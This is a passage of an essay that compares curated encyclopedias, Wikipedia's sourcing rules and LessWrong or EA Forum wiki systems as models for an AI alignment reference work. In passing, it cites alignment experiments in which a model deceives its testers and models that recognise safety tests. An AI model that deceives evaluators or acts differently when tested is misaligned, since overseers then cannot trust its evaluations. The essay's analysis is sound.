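Morris and Mietchen make the argument from competence by comparing encyclopedias with software. Engineers who write internet standards can settle many disputes by running the code, but there is no equivalent test for an encyclopedia article. Contributors with different standards of evidence can argue indefinitely, so at some point someone who knows the subject has to decide. They concede that a thirteen-year-old in Nebraska sometimes knows more than a physics professor, but they think the professor usually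 knows more about physics.

This is persuasive when one side of a dispute doesn't know the material. A subject editor responsible for all the related pages could also reject an edit like the softened definition of efficiency, which would break Yudkowsky's argument about corporations. Unlike authors, who can do this only for their own pages, an editor can protect pages by different people, including those who have left the field.

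Curation may also make experts more willing to contribute. Morris and Mietchen think that professionals stay away from Wikipedia because an anonymous user with no training in a subject can undo their edits. Scholarpedia's founders thought that academics need professional credit for their limited time, so the site publishes articles in a citable form. Both explanations come from people promoting alternatives to Wikipedia, but they are plausible for alignment, where there are only a few hundred specialists and they are busy.

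A second advantage is that somebody has to deal with complaints. A reader who finds a mistake in the Stanford Encyclopedia can write to a named author, and the editor can insist on a correction if the author won't make one. The encyclopedia's software also tracks who owes work and sends reminders. On the improved LessWrong wiki, by contrast, the reader who worried about careless edits could only ask whether anybody was watching for them.

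Editors can also commission pages that nobody wants to write. Muehlhauser described talented mathematicians who read the institute's material and told its staff that the argument didn't make sense. The staff would agree and explain that it was missing four of the 55 pieces that nobody had written up (he probably didn't mean the numbers literally). Authors who choose their own topics may leave such gaps for years, while an editor with a budget can pay someone to fill them.

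Finally, editors can apply one standard to the whole work. They can decide whether "context disaster" and "misgeneralization" need separate pages, and make sure that a term means the same thing on every page. Muehlhauser wanted a modular work, in which a reader who accepted that AI might arrive soon but doubted that it would be dangerous could go straight to the relevant article. That only works if the articles fit together. If each author defines terms differently, a claim the reader accepted in one article may not be the claim that the next one builds on.

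A common standard can be wrong, of course, and then every page has the same fault. This matters most for the choice of experts.

### Whether choosing the experts decides the content

Critics of curation can argue that in a divided field, whoever picks the experts also picks the conclusions. The 2012 proposal is an example. Muehlhauser didn't assume that the wiki would endorse all of the Singularity Institute's positions, but he was "pretty sure" it would recommend considerable concern about AI risk. He may well have been right about the risk. But a skeptic could have made the same prediction without considering the arguments, because the institute's researchers would have been the editors and many of the outside experts he had in mind already worked on such risks or took part in LessWrong. One commenter, who proposed a companion question-and-answer site, thought visitors to the wiki would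 naturally wonder where the people who disagreed were.

This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An editor who requires refereed publications will choose more academics, and one who looks for respected Alignment Forum members will choose more people who share that forum's concerns. Both are reasonable ways to identify expertise, but they could produce quite different pages on how hard alignment is likely to be.

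The first experts chosen can also influence who is chosen later. On Scholarpedia, only authors who become curators can sponsor new articles. The site relies on its editors to stop curators from colluding to approve bad articles, but this offers little protection when curators honestly share a blind spot.

The obvious remedy is a mixed panel, and a simple calculation shows how large it may have to be. Suppose an editor picks panel members at random from a large pool of qualified people, and a share *p* of the pool holds a certain view. The chance that a panel of *n* people includes nobody who holds it is:

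chance of leaving the view out = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 30 percent of the experts in a pool hold a view, a panel of five drawn at random will include none of them about 17 percent of the time, and a panel of ten about 3 percent. If only 10 percent hold it, the figures are 59 and 35 percent, and even a panel of 20 would leave the view out about one time in eight. A specialty with a few dozen competent people can't supply panels of 20 for every page.

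Editors can do better than random selection by deliberately inviting someone from each side, but they have to know which sides exist and consider them respectable enough to include. Even then, a lone dissenter on a panel of ten can lose every vote. Scholarpedia avoids this last problem by letting any invited reviewer reject an article, but on a bitterly disputed topic that rule might leave readers with no article.

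The International AI Safety Report has many governments choose its panel members, which makes it hard for one school of thought to fill the panel. This is probably the best protection available at present, but people from different countries can hold the same views, and thirty governments might all nominate cautious senior academics. The writers also have the final say, so a balanced panel guarantees only that they hear objections. A volunteer reference work could not easily organize anything similar.

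Recording dissent requires less agreement. Citizendium let experts disagree with the main text in signed articles on a page attached to it. The site could also refuse further articles from one point of view until it had some from the others. This rule directly addresses the problem of an editor who keeps inviting friends, but it depends on people with other views agreeing to write and on the site accepting them as experts. The relevant group of editors decided on questionable submissions by majority vote, so the majority could still exclude a minority it regarded as cranks.

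The Stanford Encyclopedia has less room for dissent on the page. Its editors disclaim responsibility for an author's views, and critics can complain, but the editor decides whether a complaint is valid. Critics can appeal to the rule that an entry must reflect the balance of the literature. That rule works less well in alignment, where the balance depends on whether one counts journal articles, preprints or forum posts. The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts in its main text, so its writers choose how to word them.

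Disclosing interests takes less work than either remedy and should be routine. Readers ought to know if the person describing a company's safety tests works for that company or for a competitor. But they can't tell from a list of employers that someone has spent ten years defending a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's checks on self-citation address that problem more directly, and an alignment work could copy them with little effort.

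Some interests are even harder to declare. A commenter on the 2012 proposal observed that LessWrong users could bluntly dismiss an established researcher's views on AI, while the institute's staff had to be respectful because they needed good relations with academics. Editors at any organization that depends on funders, governments or AI companies may feel the same pressure, and might soften a page without having any conflict of interest that would show up on a disclosure form.

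These remedies make the choice of experts matter less, but the editors still make it. Other designs also involve selection, since an author-owned site contains only what its authors chose to write. But a biased editor can affect every page, including those that would have explained the opposing view, whereas a biased author usually spoils only a few. If the editors are named and explain how they chose their experts, readers at least know who is responsible.

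## The case for open editing under sourcing rules

Wikipedia's contributors are supposed to report what reliable publications have already stated, so much of the choice of experts falls to the journals, book publishers and newspapers that decide what to print. Wikipedia calls all its contributors "editors", but unlike the Stanford Encyclopedia's editors, they have no power to commission an article or approve its text.

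### Three rules about content

Under Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy, writers tried to present a subject so that its supporters and opponents could both agree with the text. The drafters accepted that some ideologues would agree only to a forceful statement of their own view.

The current rule depends less on agreement than on what people have published. Contributors must cover the significant views in reliable sources, each in rough proportion to its prominence there, which Wikipedia calls due weight. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, they may leave out the views of a tiny minority, except in an article devoted to those views. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's contributors doesn't count. When sources disagree, contributors say who holds each position instead of stating one as fact.

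Verifiability means readers can check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. A contributor who is certain of something still has to find a reliable source that has already published it. Quotations need a citation, as does anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. For science, the best sources are usually peer-reviewed publications, but contributors can also use textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers.

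Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids claims that no reliable source has published, including new conclusions drawn from published facts. If one source supports A and another supports B, a contributor can't add "therefore C" unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the topic. In the policy's example, saying that the United Nations exists to keep the peace "but" there have been 160 wars since its creation implies that it has failed, while saying "and only 160 wars" implies that it has succeeded.

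The same policy lets contributors use a research paper only for a plain description of what the researchers did and found. Any interpretation needs a secondary source, such as a review article. For example, a contributor could cite a paper on an alignment experiment for the share of trials in which a model deceived its testers, but not for their own conclusion that the training method doesn't work.

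These rules apply even where readers could check the reasoning themselves. In mathematics, a proof is no substitute for a citation, according to *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to Wikipedia by three mathematical researchers and a pseudonymous editor.

### Who may edit and who settles disputes

Bruylant warned that Arbital's pages "are not yours to control", and Wikipedia has a formal policy that nobody owns an article, including the person who started it. People who lose an argument over an article also can't start a second one on the same subject to present their side, so Wikipedia has no equivalent of an Arbital lens for dissenters.

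Some people should nevertheless avoid editing certain pages because they have a conflict of interest, meaning a relationship, financial or otherwise, with the subject. Wikipedia strongly discourages them from editing those articles directly, and it requires paid editors to disclose that they are paid. In alignment, many of the best-informed people have such conflicts. An Anthropic employee shouldn't rewrite the article on Anthropic, for example, and researchers should be wary of describing their own theories.

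A subject also has to be "notable" to qualify for a Wikipedia article, which requires coverage in reliable, independent sources. Eppstein and colleagues suggest that a mathematical concept should at least appear in publications by several groups of authors who don't overlap. An idea that only one research team works on would usually fail this test.

The rule on self-published sources matters most for alignment. Under the verifiability policy, blogs, newsletters and forum posts are "largely not acceptable", with an exception for established experts whose earlier work in the field has appeared in reliable, independent publications. Even then, contributors should be cautious, because if the information is worth including, someone else has probably published it independently. The exception never covers claims about other living people.

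Contributors settle disputes by consensus, usually on the "talk page" attached to each article. Anyone who wants to include disputed material has to persuade the others. If they can't agree, they can take the question to a noticeboard, such as the one on whether a source is reliable. They can also open a "request for comment", which invites other contributors to join the discussion, often for about a month. An uninvolved contributor can then judge the outcome, giving more weight to arguments based on policy than to the number of people on each side.

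No one on Wikipedia has the final say over content, as a Stanford editor does. Administrators deal with behavior, and can block people who undo others' changes to an article more than three times in 24 hours (Medelyan, Milne and colleagues, 2008, *Mining meaning from Wikipedia*). An elected Arbitration Committee handles the most serious conflicts between contributors, but it too rules on conduct rather than content.

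Wikipedia has recently restricted machine-written text too. In November 2025 it adopted a guideline against using large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reported that by March 2026 contributors had broadened this to a ban on generating or rewriting any article content. Contributors may still use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the suggestions, or to translate articles from other language editions under separate guidance.

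Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models justifies the ban on the grounds that such text often violates the core content rules. But the ban also covers text that follows those rules, so a contributor who checked every citation in a good machine-written paragraph would still break the rule by adding it. The ban probably saves volunteers a lot of checking, but it also prevents them from updating alignment articles the way the Longterm Wiki updates its pages.

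### One edit, step by step

Suppose a researcher writes an Alignment Forum post arguing that safety tests will become less informative as AI systems get better at recognizing them. She adds two sentences about this to Wikipedia's article on AI alignment and cites her post.

The researcher already has a problem under the conflict-of-interest rule because she is promoting her own work. Another contributor then removes her sentences, citing "self-published source." The verifiability policy requires anyone who removes material with a good-faith citation to name a specific problem, and this reason qualifies. The researcher now has to justify restoring the sentences. If she just keeps restoring them, an administrator may block her, even if her argument is correct.

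She could claim the exception for established experts by showing that she has published refereed papers on testing AI systems. If people on the talk page disagree, they can ask at the reliable sources noticeboard. In a March 2025 discussion on Wikipedia's noticeboard (*Archive 470*, 2025), one contributor argued that an Nvidia engineer was an expert on nearly anything to do with graphics chips. The contributor added that the programming interface in question was clearly within his expertise because he had created it.

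The researcher's case is harder because she is defending a prediction that other experts might reject, whereas the engineer had created the thing he was an authority on. If her prediction contradicts the prevailing view, contributors can demand several high-quality sources. Even if they accept her post as a source, they may decide under the due weight rule that one post doesn't deserve two sentences in an article about the whole field.

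To avoid citing herself, she might cite one published paper showing that models can often recognize a test and another showing that companies rely on tests when deciding whether to release a model. She then concludes that companies are releasing models on poor evidence. She has no source for that inference, so another contributor removes the conclusion as original research.

She could also disclose her interest on the talk page and let someone else decide whether to mention the post. Eppstein and colleagues recommend this to mathematicians who want to suggest their own papers. This deals with the conflict of interest, although a researcher who edits under a pseudonym would have to reveal who she is. But whoever makes the edit still needs an acceptable source.

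Her best option may be to get the argument published elsewhere. What contributors can then write depends on who publishes it:

| New source | What the article can now include | What contributors still need |
|---|---|---|
| Her own paper in a refereed journal | Her argument, under her name, and a plain description of her results | A secondary source for any judgment of its importance |
| A newspaper report | The argument and the reaction to it, as the newspaper describes them | A better source for technical details |
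| A review article comparing it with other views | The argument's place in the wider debate | Agreement on how much space it deserves |
| Substantial coverage by several independent groups | Possibly a separate article on the argument | Agreement that it is distinct enough from related topics |

Contributors might reject the researcher's two sentences in January and accept them in September, though her reasoning hasn't changed, only because a journal or newspaper has published something in the meantime. Publication doesn't guarantee acceptance, since contributors can still agree that a well-sourced statement doesn't improve the article.

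A real dispute in 2025 followed a similar course. Two LessWrong users, Jo and Noah, had started Wikipedia's article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Their post, *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia*, encouraged others to fill similar gaps. A commenter who had written much of the article then reported that someone was removing passages for citing preprints, even heavily cited ones. A conflict-of-interest complaint on the article's talk page also pointed to the LessWrong post.

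This is one side's account, but another commenter had already warned that a crowd of enthusiasts from LessWrong would look like interested parties even if they broke no rules. The person whose text had been removed said they would rather write something separate than get drawn into the argument. Wikipedia may therefore have lost a specialist by applying a rule roughly as its contributors intended.

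### What readers gain from sources

The main argument for Wikipedia's approach is that readers can check a source more easily than a credential. El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, argues that critics often judge knowledge by the status of the person who supplies it, while Wikipedia's rules require proof from contributors. According to Wikipedia's page on expert editors, the site has no procedure for deciding who is a genuine expert, and experts can be wrong and can reasonably disagree.

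Open editing under sourcing rules is attractive in alignment, where credentials are a poor guide. A citation requirement applies equally to Yudkowsky and a company's chief scientist. The requirement is an imperfect check, since a reader needs some expertise to tell whether a technical paper supports the sentence that cites it, but a reader without that expertise can still find the paper and ask someone who has it.

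Open editing also keeps any one faction from controlling a page. If the editors of a curated work share a blind spot, a critic has to persuade them before the text changes. On Wikipedia, the critic can change the text immediately, and people who defend the old version have to cite sources for it. Admirers and opponents of Yudkowsky would have to share one article on him, and neither group could appeal to seniority.

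Medelyan and colleagues connect this process with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that true beliefs are those that all sincere members of a "community of inquiry" would eventually reach. He thought such a community would correct its own mistakes if it was broad enough and had enough time. On this view, Wikipedia's contributors don't each need to be reliable. But agent foundations may have too few specialists to correct mistakes this way, and findings elsewhere in alignment may be out of date before the community agrees on them.

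Errors are also more visible on Wikipedia than in most reference works. Anyone can read an article's history, and contributors mark doubtful statements with a "citation needed" tag. El Louadi found that more than 604,000 pages had at least one of these tags in June 2025, and counts the tags as a strength because they warn readers where evidence is missing. That is reasonable, but it also means that many statements had not yet been checked.

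Philosophers disagree about how far this process justifies trust. K. Brad Wray objected that scientists stake their reputations on what they publish, whereas Wikipedia's contributors lose little if they are wrong. P. D. Magnus argued that Wikipedia makes it hard to assess a text in the usual ways, such as by considering the author's authority or whether the writing sounds competent. Two very different people may have written the two halves of a paragraph.

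Citations partly answer both of them, because they lead to an author who does have a reputation to lose. This helps only if the contributor represented that author correctly, and most readers presumably don't check.

Don Fallis defended Wikipedia by comparing it with what people would otherwise read. For alignment, that might be a company's announcement, a forum post or a chatbot's answer, and a page with citations compares fairly well with those. El Louadi also credits Fallis with the idea that popular articles are more reliable because more people watch them. Obscure articles get less protection, and an account of an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", survived on Wikipedia from 2007 to 2012. Wikipedia's general article on AI alignment probably has enough readers to keep it reliable, but an article on a minor alignment theory might not.

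### What the rules cost a young field

Specialists often object that their knowledge gives them no authority on Wikipedia. Its page on expert editors offers them no "additional powers or respect". Eppstein and colleagues agree that mathematicians shouldn't expect deference, but they think expertise is still useful because an expert knows which references to use and how to summarize them. They advise experts to write about the background a student would need to understand their research, rather than the research itself.

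An alignment researcher could easily follow this advice. For example, someone with a theory of how AI systems acquire goals could improve the articles on the training methods the theory assumes. But on a contested question, the researcher may have to argue with somebody who knows less and has more free time, and it may be hard to find anyone else to judge the argument. Eppstein and colleagues report that feedback on advanced mathematics is slow and sometimes shallow because so few contributors know enough to review it.

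The ban on original research can also make explanations worse. Eppstein and colleagues imagine a mathematician who writes about "non-Riemannian hypersquares", a fictitious subject that nobody has popularized. She has no published analogy to borrow, so her article is short and full of jargon. Her colleagues can follow it, but students can't. A Wikipedia contributor explaining corrigibility would also need to find a good published example, whereas Yudkowsky could invent his own on Arbital.

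Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, fell out with him over the role of expert opinion before starting Citizendium. In a 2021 interview that El Louadi cites, Sanger made a different complaint, that Wikipedia was no longer neutral and mainly reflected the establishment's viewpoint. He blamed this on its reliance on official sources and the hidden influence of paid editors.

The complaints that Wikipedia defers too little to experts and too much to the establishment could both be right, because it gives no authority to an expert who edits a page and a great deal to the institutions that publish its sources. An alignment researcher can't use their own reading of a company's safety tests as a source, but might be able to cite a reporter's summary of the same tests. Journal and newspaper editors therefore choose the experts, though they at least don't choose them with Wikipedia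 in mind.

A more practical objection is that the rules lag behind a field that publishes on forums and preprint servers. Wikipedia's page on independent sources distinguishes three questions to ask about any source, and they sort typical alignment sources as follows:

| Source | Self-published? | Independent of the subject? | Primary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's report on tests of its own model | Yes | No | Yes |
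| A forum post reviewing experiments by people the author has no ties to | Yes | Yes | No |
| A journal paper on its authors' own experiment | No | No | Yes |
| A journal review of other people's experiments | No | Yes | No |

A forum post criticizing someone else's work is independent and secondary, as contributors want a source to be, but they will usually reject it because its author published it without outside review. Much of the field's best criticism is published this way. The exception for experts' self-published work would admit some of it, but not posts by a researcher who has published only on forums, however much their peers respect them.

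Defenders could reply that the delay is useful, because many new arguments turn out to be wrong and a general encyclopedia shouldn't be the first to endorse them. Researchers can also create more sources for Wikipedia to cite, which seems better than asking it for an exemption from its sourcing rules. The planned alignment journal would provide refereed papers, and the International AI Safety Report already provides a summary of the evidence, written by people with no stake in most of the studies.

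However, the wait may never end for minority views. The no original research policy quotes Wales's advice that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, "whether it's true or not", except perhaps in a subsidiary article. Under that rule, three people with a correct but unpopular theory of alignment would have to convince others elsewhere before adding it.

Leaving a topic out isn't always a loss. In a comment on the mechanistic interpretability post, an agent foundations researcher wrote that the specialty couldn't yet be said to exist and that an article about it would be one person's opinion of what it should become. The researcher had considered writing a review but decided that too few people meant the same thing by the term. Applying Wikipedia's notability rule would lead to much the same conclusion.

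The worry about press coverage is harder to answer. Newspapers count as reliable sources, and they write far more about lawsuits, chatbots and warnings of extinction than about technical work. An article that followed this coverage closely could satisfy the due weight rule and still give a poor picture of alignment research. Contributors can respond that scholarly sources usually carry more weight on scientific questions. They already refuse to rely on newspapers for medical claims, and a similar standard for technical claims about AI would help, provided there is enough peer-reviewed work to use instead.

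Sourcing rules wouldn't prevent selective use of good sources. One EA Forum commenter complained that Wikipedia's article on cryonics, the practice of freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them, dwelt on companies that had failed before 1973 and barely explained how later organizations protect their funds. The commenter conceded that most of the article's claims were true. If the complaint is fair, a reader could check every citation and still be misled.

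### Wikipedia or a separate wiki

In 2021 effective altruists debated whether to improve Wikipedia or build a reference work of their own. Pablo Stafforini, a Wikipedia editor of 17 years, was writing articles for a dedicated wiki. He had first spent a few months adding material on effective altruism to Wikipedia, and he chose a separate site partly because he was "pretty disappointed with the outcome".

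One critic of the plan thought Wikipedia's notability rule was about 90 percent benefit and 10 percent drawback. The critic thought that the most useful topics to cover would be those outsiders had already noticed, and that anyone who wanted these ideas to become mainstream would eventually have to convince outsiders. Stafforini replied that the rule was a very poor guide for a specialized work. He agreed with another participant that "patient philanthropy", investing money now to give more later, would fail Wikipedia's test, and he considered it a good example of why the forum's wiki needed a different test.

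The critic came to accept that notability was a bigger problem than they had thought. Aaron Gertler, who worked on the wiki at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the forum, also wanted to be able to pay writers. He recalled an earlier project that had paid people to write Wikipedia articles on related topics until Wikipedia banned the project's most important editor. He had also heard from many people that Wikipedia intimidated newcomers.

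The critic worried mainly about upkeep, since several earlier wikis about effective altruism had failed. Gertler estimated that spending three hours a year on each of 500 articles would take 125 hours of work a month. Stafforini gave himself about a 65 percent chance of either staying on the project full-time for five years or finding a replacement. On Wikipedia, other people would have covered the cost of running the site and done much of the routine maintenance.

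Contributors could write for Wikipedia as well as other outlets. Reducing Suffering's *The value of Wikipedia contributions in social sciences* advises people planning a factual piece to consider adding the material to Wikipedia, either instead or as well. In November 2021, imp4rtial and Stafforini (2021), in *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected*, encouraged altruists to improve articles on important topics with many or influential readers, but thought a specialized wiki was the better place for niche subjects. By April 2022, the EA Forum Wiki's *Wikis* entry linked to a group of Wikipedia contributors working on topics related to effective altruism.

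An experienced editor who commented on the November post was less optimistic and advised people to keep copies of whatever they wrote, since others might delete it years later for reasons the writer would find unconvincing. The editor also warned that recruiting editors through a forum could lead to accusations of organizing allies to influence Wikipedia. The mechanistic interpretability dispute suggests this was good advice.

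This division of work still seems sensible for alignment. Wikipedia is the better place for established subjects with good independent sources, because it reaches people who would never visit a specialist site. It is also used to train AI models. A commenter on the mechanistic interpretability post noted that the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, included 3.4 repetitions of Wikipedia. But a term such as "context disaster" probably has too little independent coverage for a Wikipedia article, so readers need another site to look it up.

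## The case for letting a forum's users edit

LessWrong can host a page on "context disaster" because its users don't have to wait for a journal or newspaper to write about a term. LessWrong's guidelines suggest that a new tag have at least three good posts on the site, preferably by two or more authors. Since the Arbital import, users can also create wiki pages that aren't tags, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, so a page no longer needs several posts on its topic.

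### How users tag and vote

Any LessWrong user can create a tag, edit its description, and apply it to any post, including their own. Users also vote on whether the tag stays there. Under the *Tagging FAQ* that LessWrong maintains, applying a tag counts as a vote for its relevance to the post, and removing it counts as a vote against:

relevance score = points from votes for the tag − points from votes against it

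The post carries the tag while this score is above zero. The score also sets the default order of posts on the tag's page, so it affects what a newcomer reads first.

A vote's points depend on the voter's karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists a normal vote as worth 1 point from a new user and 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 3 from a user with 100 karma, 9 from a user with 10,000, and at most 16. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same scale.

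Suppose new users tag a post "Corrigibility", and a veteran with 10,000 karma thinks it misuses the term:

| Votes for the tag | The veteran's vote against | Score | Does the post carry the tag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new users, strong votes (1 point each) | Strong (9 points) | −1 | No |
| 9 new users, strong votes (1 point each) | Strong (9 points) | 0 | No |
| 10 new users, strong votes (1 point each) | Strong (9 points) | 1 | Yes |
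| 4 users with 100 karma, strong votes (3 points each) | Strong (9 points) | 3 | Yes |
| 3 new users, normal votes (1 point each) | Normal (2 points) | 1 | Yes |

The veteran can outvote nine newcomers, but only by using a strong vote. Voting power also grows much more slowly than karma, so someone with a hundred times as much karma as another user may have only three times the voting power. The number of voters probably matters more. One active tagger, commenting on LessWrong's 2020 call for volunteers, described voting on relevance as underserved. If only two or three people vote on a post, one strong vote from a veteran will usually decide the result.

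The LessWrong team can override any of these votes and sometimes does, for example when it splits one tag into two. It also reviews all new tags and makes the final decision on which tags exist and how they are described.

At least early on, it used this power rather informally. A user created a tag called "Debate (AI safety technique)", then noticed that "AI safety via debate" already existed. Both names refer to a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. The user looked for rules about conflicting tags but found none. A staff member replied that the team hadn't discussed the question much and suggested a procedure on the spot.

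### Grades, tone and votes on edits

Moderators also grade tags, and ordinary users can only ask them to change a grade. Every tag starts as a Stub. Under the grading scheme that LessWrong introduced in 2020, a C-Class tag has a basic description and usually five to ten decent posts. A B-Class tag explains its topic well and has great posts. To reach A-Class, a tag also needs links to related topics and outside resources, advice on what to read, and enough votes to order the posts well. The "Flagged" grade is for tags with serious problems, such as duplicating another tag.

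These grades measure how useful a tag is to someone exploring a topic. Clear and engaging descriptions earn higher grades, but correctness isn't a separate criterion, so an A-Class grade doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

LessWrong allows a looser tone than Wikipedia, though an encyclopedic tone is fine too. Its guidelines invite users to write descriptions the way they would say them, on the grounds that the audience is narrower and the site is "less constrained to keep everything really defensible". This freedom probably makes descriptions easier to write and more pleasant to read. A looser tone is riskier on a contested claim, because a reader may mistake one user's confident aside for the settled view of the field.

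LessWrong has replaced its votes on individual revisions with page likes. The import post points out that even if the votes had encouraged good edits, readers would still have had no way to judge a page. Each score applied to only one change, so an excellent correction to a terrible page might have scored well while the page remained terrible.

### What the EA Forum asks of a new entry

The EA Forum has stricter rules. An older version of the EA Wiki's FAQ recommended that users first propose most new entries in a discussion thread, although they could create an obviously worthwhile one directly. By May 2023 this process was "mostly on hiatus".

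Anyone with an account can now add a topic or edit an existing page, but the forum's facilitation team vets every new topic before it becomes permanent. According to the EA Wiki's current FAQ, the topic must be a central theme of at least three existing posts by different authors, not counting the person who adds it. That person must also write at least a couple of sentences to define the term and explain how to use the tag. The team won't reject a useful topic just because it lacks a full article.

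The team rejects topics that people create to establish a new term. It also usually rejects pages about individuals, except for people like the philosopher Peter Singer whose ideas come up often. Branwen gives the example of a researcher who creates an entry for their own phrase, "Reward is not the optimization target". On this forum, that researcher would have to wait until three other people had written about the idea. This resembles Wikipedia's notability rule, but the forum's own users supply the coverage, so a topic like "patient philanthropy" could qualify years before any newspaper mentioned it.

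EA Forum entries are supposed to sound like an encyclopedia. Writers should avoid value judgments and shouldn't state as fact anything a reasonable person would dispute. They should add references when appropriate, but the FAQ doesn't require the references to be independent or reviewed.

### Machine-written text

Both forums changed their rules on machine-written text in 2026, mainly for posts. LessWrong's current policy, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to use a labeled block for text that a language model wrote or substantially revised. Authors may use a model for light editing or research without a label. Software automatically rejects posts that appear to contain too much unlabeled machine writing, even from established users.

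The EA Forum initially asked authors to disclose machine-written text themselves. Some people disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort machine-written essays that they claimed to have edited heavily. Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that since July 2026 the site has scanned every post and labeled it by how much of it seems to be machine-written. Posts below a certain level get no label.

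Neither policy sets a specific rule for wiki pages, whereas Wikipedia bans machine-generated text from its articles. LessWrong's main argument for labels is that readers want to know what the person who signed a post believes. That argument is weaker for a tag description, which several people may have edited and nobody signs. But a description can contain errors that its editor never checked, so readers might reasonably expect a label there too.

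### Why a forum's users are well placed to write

In alignment, the strongest argument for forum editing is that much of the literature is already on the forum. In the earlier example, Wikipedia's contributors removed a researcher's argument about safety tests because she cited her own post. On LessWrong she could add the same two sentences to a relevant page, link to the post, and tag it. Nobody would object that the source was self-published. The team's call for volunteers even asked authors to check that their own posts had the right tags. Someone who thought the researcher was wrong could rewrite the sentences or link to a rebuttal.

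A forum's users also don't have to summarize an argument before readers can find it. In *skunnavakkam's Shortform*, skunnavakkam (2025) asked whether alignment had a useful wiki. In the discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka argued that the best reference for most concepts is the post that introduced them. He thought a wiki that repeated those posts would waste effort and give "totally disproportionate canonicity to random people editing the wiki pages". A tag page instead links readers to the original post and to later posts that criticize or extend it.

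Old posts benefit most from this. When LessWrong called for volunteers in 2020, in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, the site had 81 posts on anthropics, written over 11 years. Anthropics is the study of what we can infer from our existence as observers. Nobody had posted on the subject for four months, so a visitor to the front page would not have known the posts existed.

Contributing to a forum's wiki takes little effort. One user welcomed tagging as a way to help without needing brilliant original ideas, and went on to do a lot of it. Volunteers tagged all of the roughly 4,700 posts with at least 25 karma by late August, partly because a broad label such as "AI" or "Rationality" was enough for a post to count. Even so, volunteers would be very unlikely to write thousands of encyclopedia paragraphs in a similar time.

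Easy contributions can also attract better ones. During the same campaign, a user created a tag for category theory, a branch of mathematics, despite knowing very little about it. Another user objected that the description was uninformative and dismissive of a field with almost 70 years of work behind it, but hesitated to change it without support. The tag's creator told the critic to go ahead, and the critic rewrote it. Staff encouraged both users, reasoning that a poor description was better than none.

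This worked because somebody who knew the subject happened to be reading the thread. Without that reader, the bad description might have stayed up for years. It is reasonable to expect the average forum user to know the literature already, but the rules don't require any particular editor to know it.

In the 2025 discussion, Habryka thought that any new wiki's main problem is attracting enough contributors, and that tagging helps because it is easier than writing. Others doubted that tagging produces much of a reference work. Garrett Baker, another user, replied to Habryka that he would prefer a few very good articles to many useless ones. He thought nearly every page that hadn't come from Arbital was bad, and that anyone who wanted a good explanation should search the posts directly. Skunnavakkam complained that the pages, unlike other encyclopedias, require readers to work through a series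 of LessWrong posts.

Habryka answered that most pages in an immature wiki will be stubs, and conceded that the system had many problems and hadn't been a priority for quite a while. Baker's harsh verdict is only one user's opinion, but it points to a real limitation. A list of posts is very helpful to a researcher who wants to know what others have written about corrigibility, but a student who wants to know what the word means needs a good explanation, which somebody has to write because votes on relevance don't produce one.

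### Whether karma favors insiders

People earn karma by writing things that a forum's existing users like, so critics worry that karma measures standing in one community more than knowledge of a subject. Czynski makes a version of this argument about LessWrong as a whole in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*. If respected users have stronger votes, their influence extends beyond what they write to everything they endorse. Other users see the resulting scores and assume that they reflect everyone's opinion.

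Czynski compares this to a party game in which players score points for matching each other's answers. If asked to name insects, they should write "spider", even if they all know that a spider isn't an insect, because each expects the others to write it. Similarly, LessWrong's users might treat a prominent person's view as the accepted one even if many of them privately doubt it. Czynski thinks this would be harmful even if the prominent people were almost always right.

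One defender of the system replied that people who have "proven themselves" should have more say than most of the internet, and listed writers who had arrived as newcomers and gone on to shape the site. Another commenter pointed out that Czynski hadn't shown that high-karma users have worse judgment than others, or that their votes were hiding valuable outside views. If high-karma users have better judgment, giving their votes more weight should improve the results. A third, who believed they were the first to propose weighted voting for LessWrong, now agreed that Czynski had identified a big downside, though not necessarily one that outweighs the benefits.

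The list of successful newcomers is decent evidence that outsiders can succeed there, but it can't include people who disagreed with the community, got a cold reception and left. However, votes on tags settle a narrower question than votes on posts, so a user can dislike a critical essay on corrigibility and still admit that it is about corrigibility.

For reference pages, I think outsiders' criticism is more likely to disappear before anyone votes. 

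LessWrong's users can tag only what is on the site, so they can't vote on a critique published in a journal or on the critic's own blog. An editor can list it among a page's outside resources, or someone can create a post that links to it, but either way a forum user must first have read it and thought it worth including. In 2020 one volunteer noticed that the tag for group rationality lacked what was probably the main article on the subject, because its author had published it elsewhere.

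The EA Forum's rules have a similar effect on vocabulary. Its FAQ gives "Risk Management" as an example of a rejected topic, because the forum's users discuss the subject under other names. That is sensible for people who already use the forum, but a professional risk manager who searched for the standard term might conclude that effective altruists had never considered the subject, and would be less likely to stay and correct them.

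### Whether staff control makes the system less open

LessWrong's staff can delete a tag, rewrite its description and overrule a vote, so critics can fairly ask how much authority its users have. The team may also reject tags on highly politicized topics, even if the site has posts about them. Its grading scheme gives the 2020 US election as an example of a possibly unsuitable subject. As AI becomes a bigger political issue, the same reasoning could exclude topics that matter to alignment, such as a dispute over a particular law.

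The team replies that its control makes users bolder. The FAQ says users can create tags "with approximate impunity" because staff review new tags and fix or remove the bad ones. The user who knew little category theory could start a page without worrying about lasting damage. A LessWrong user can also edit a description first and let others object afterwards, whereas nothing appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia until an editor approves it.

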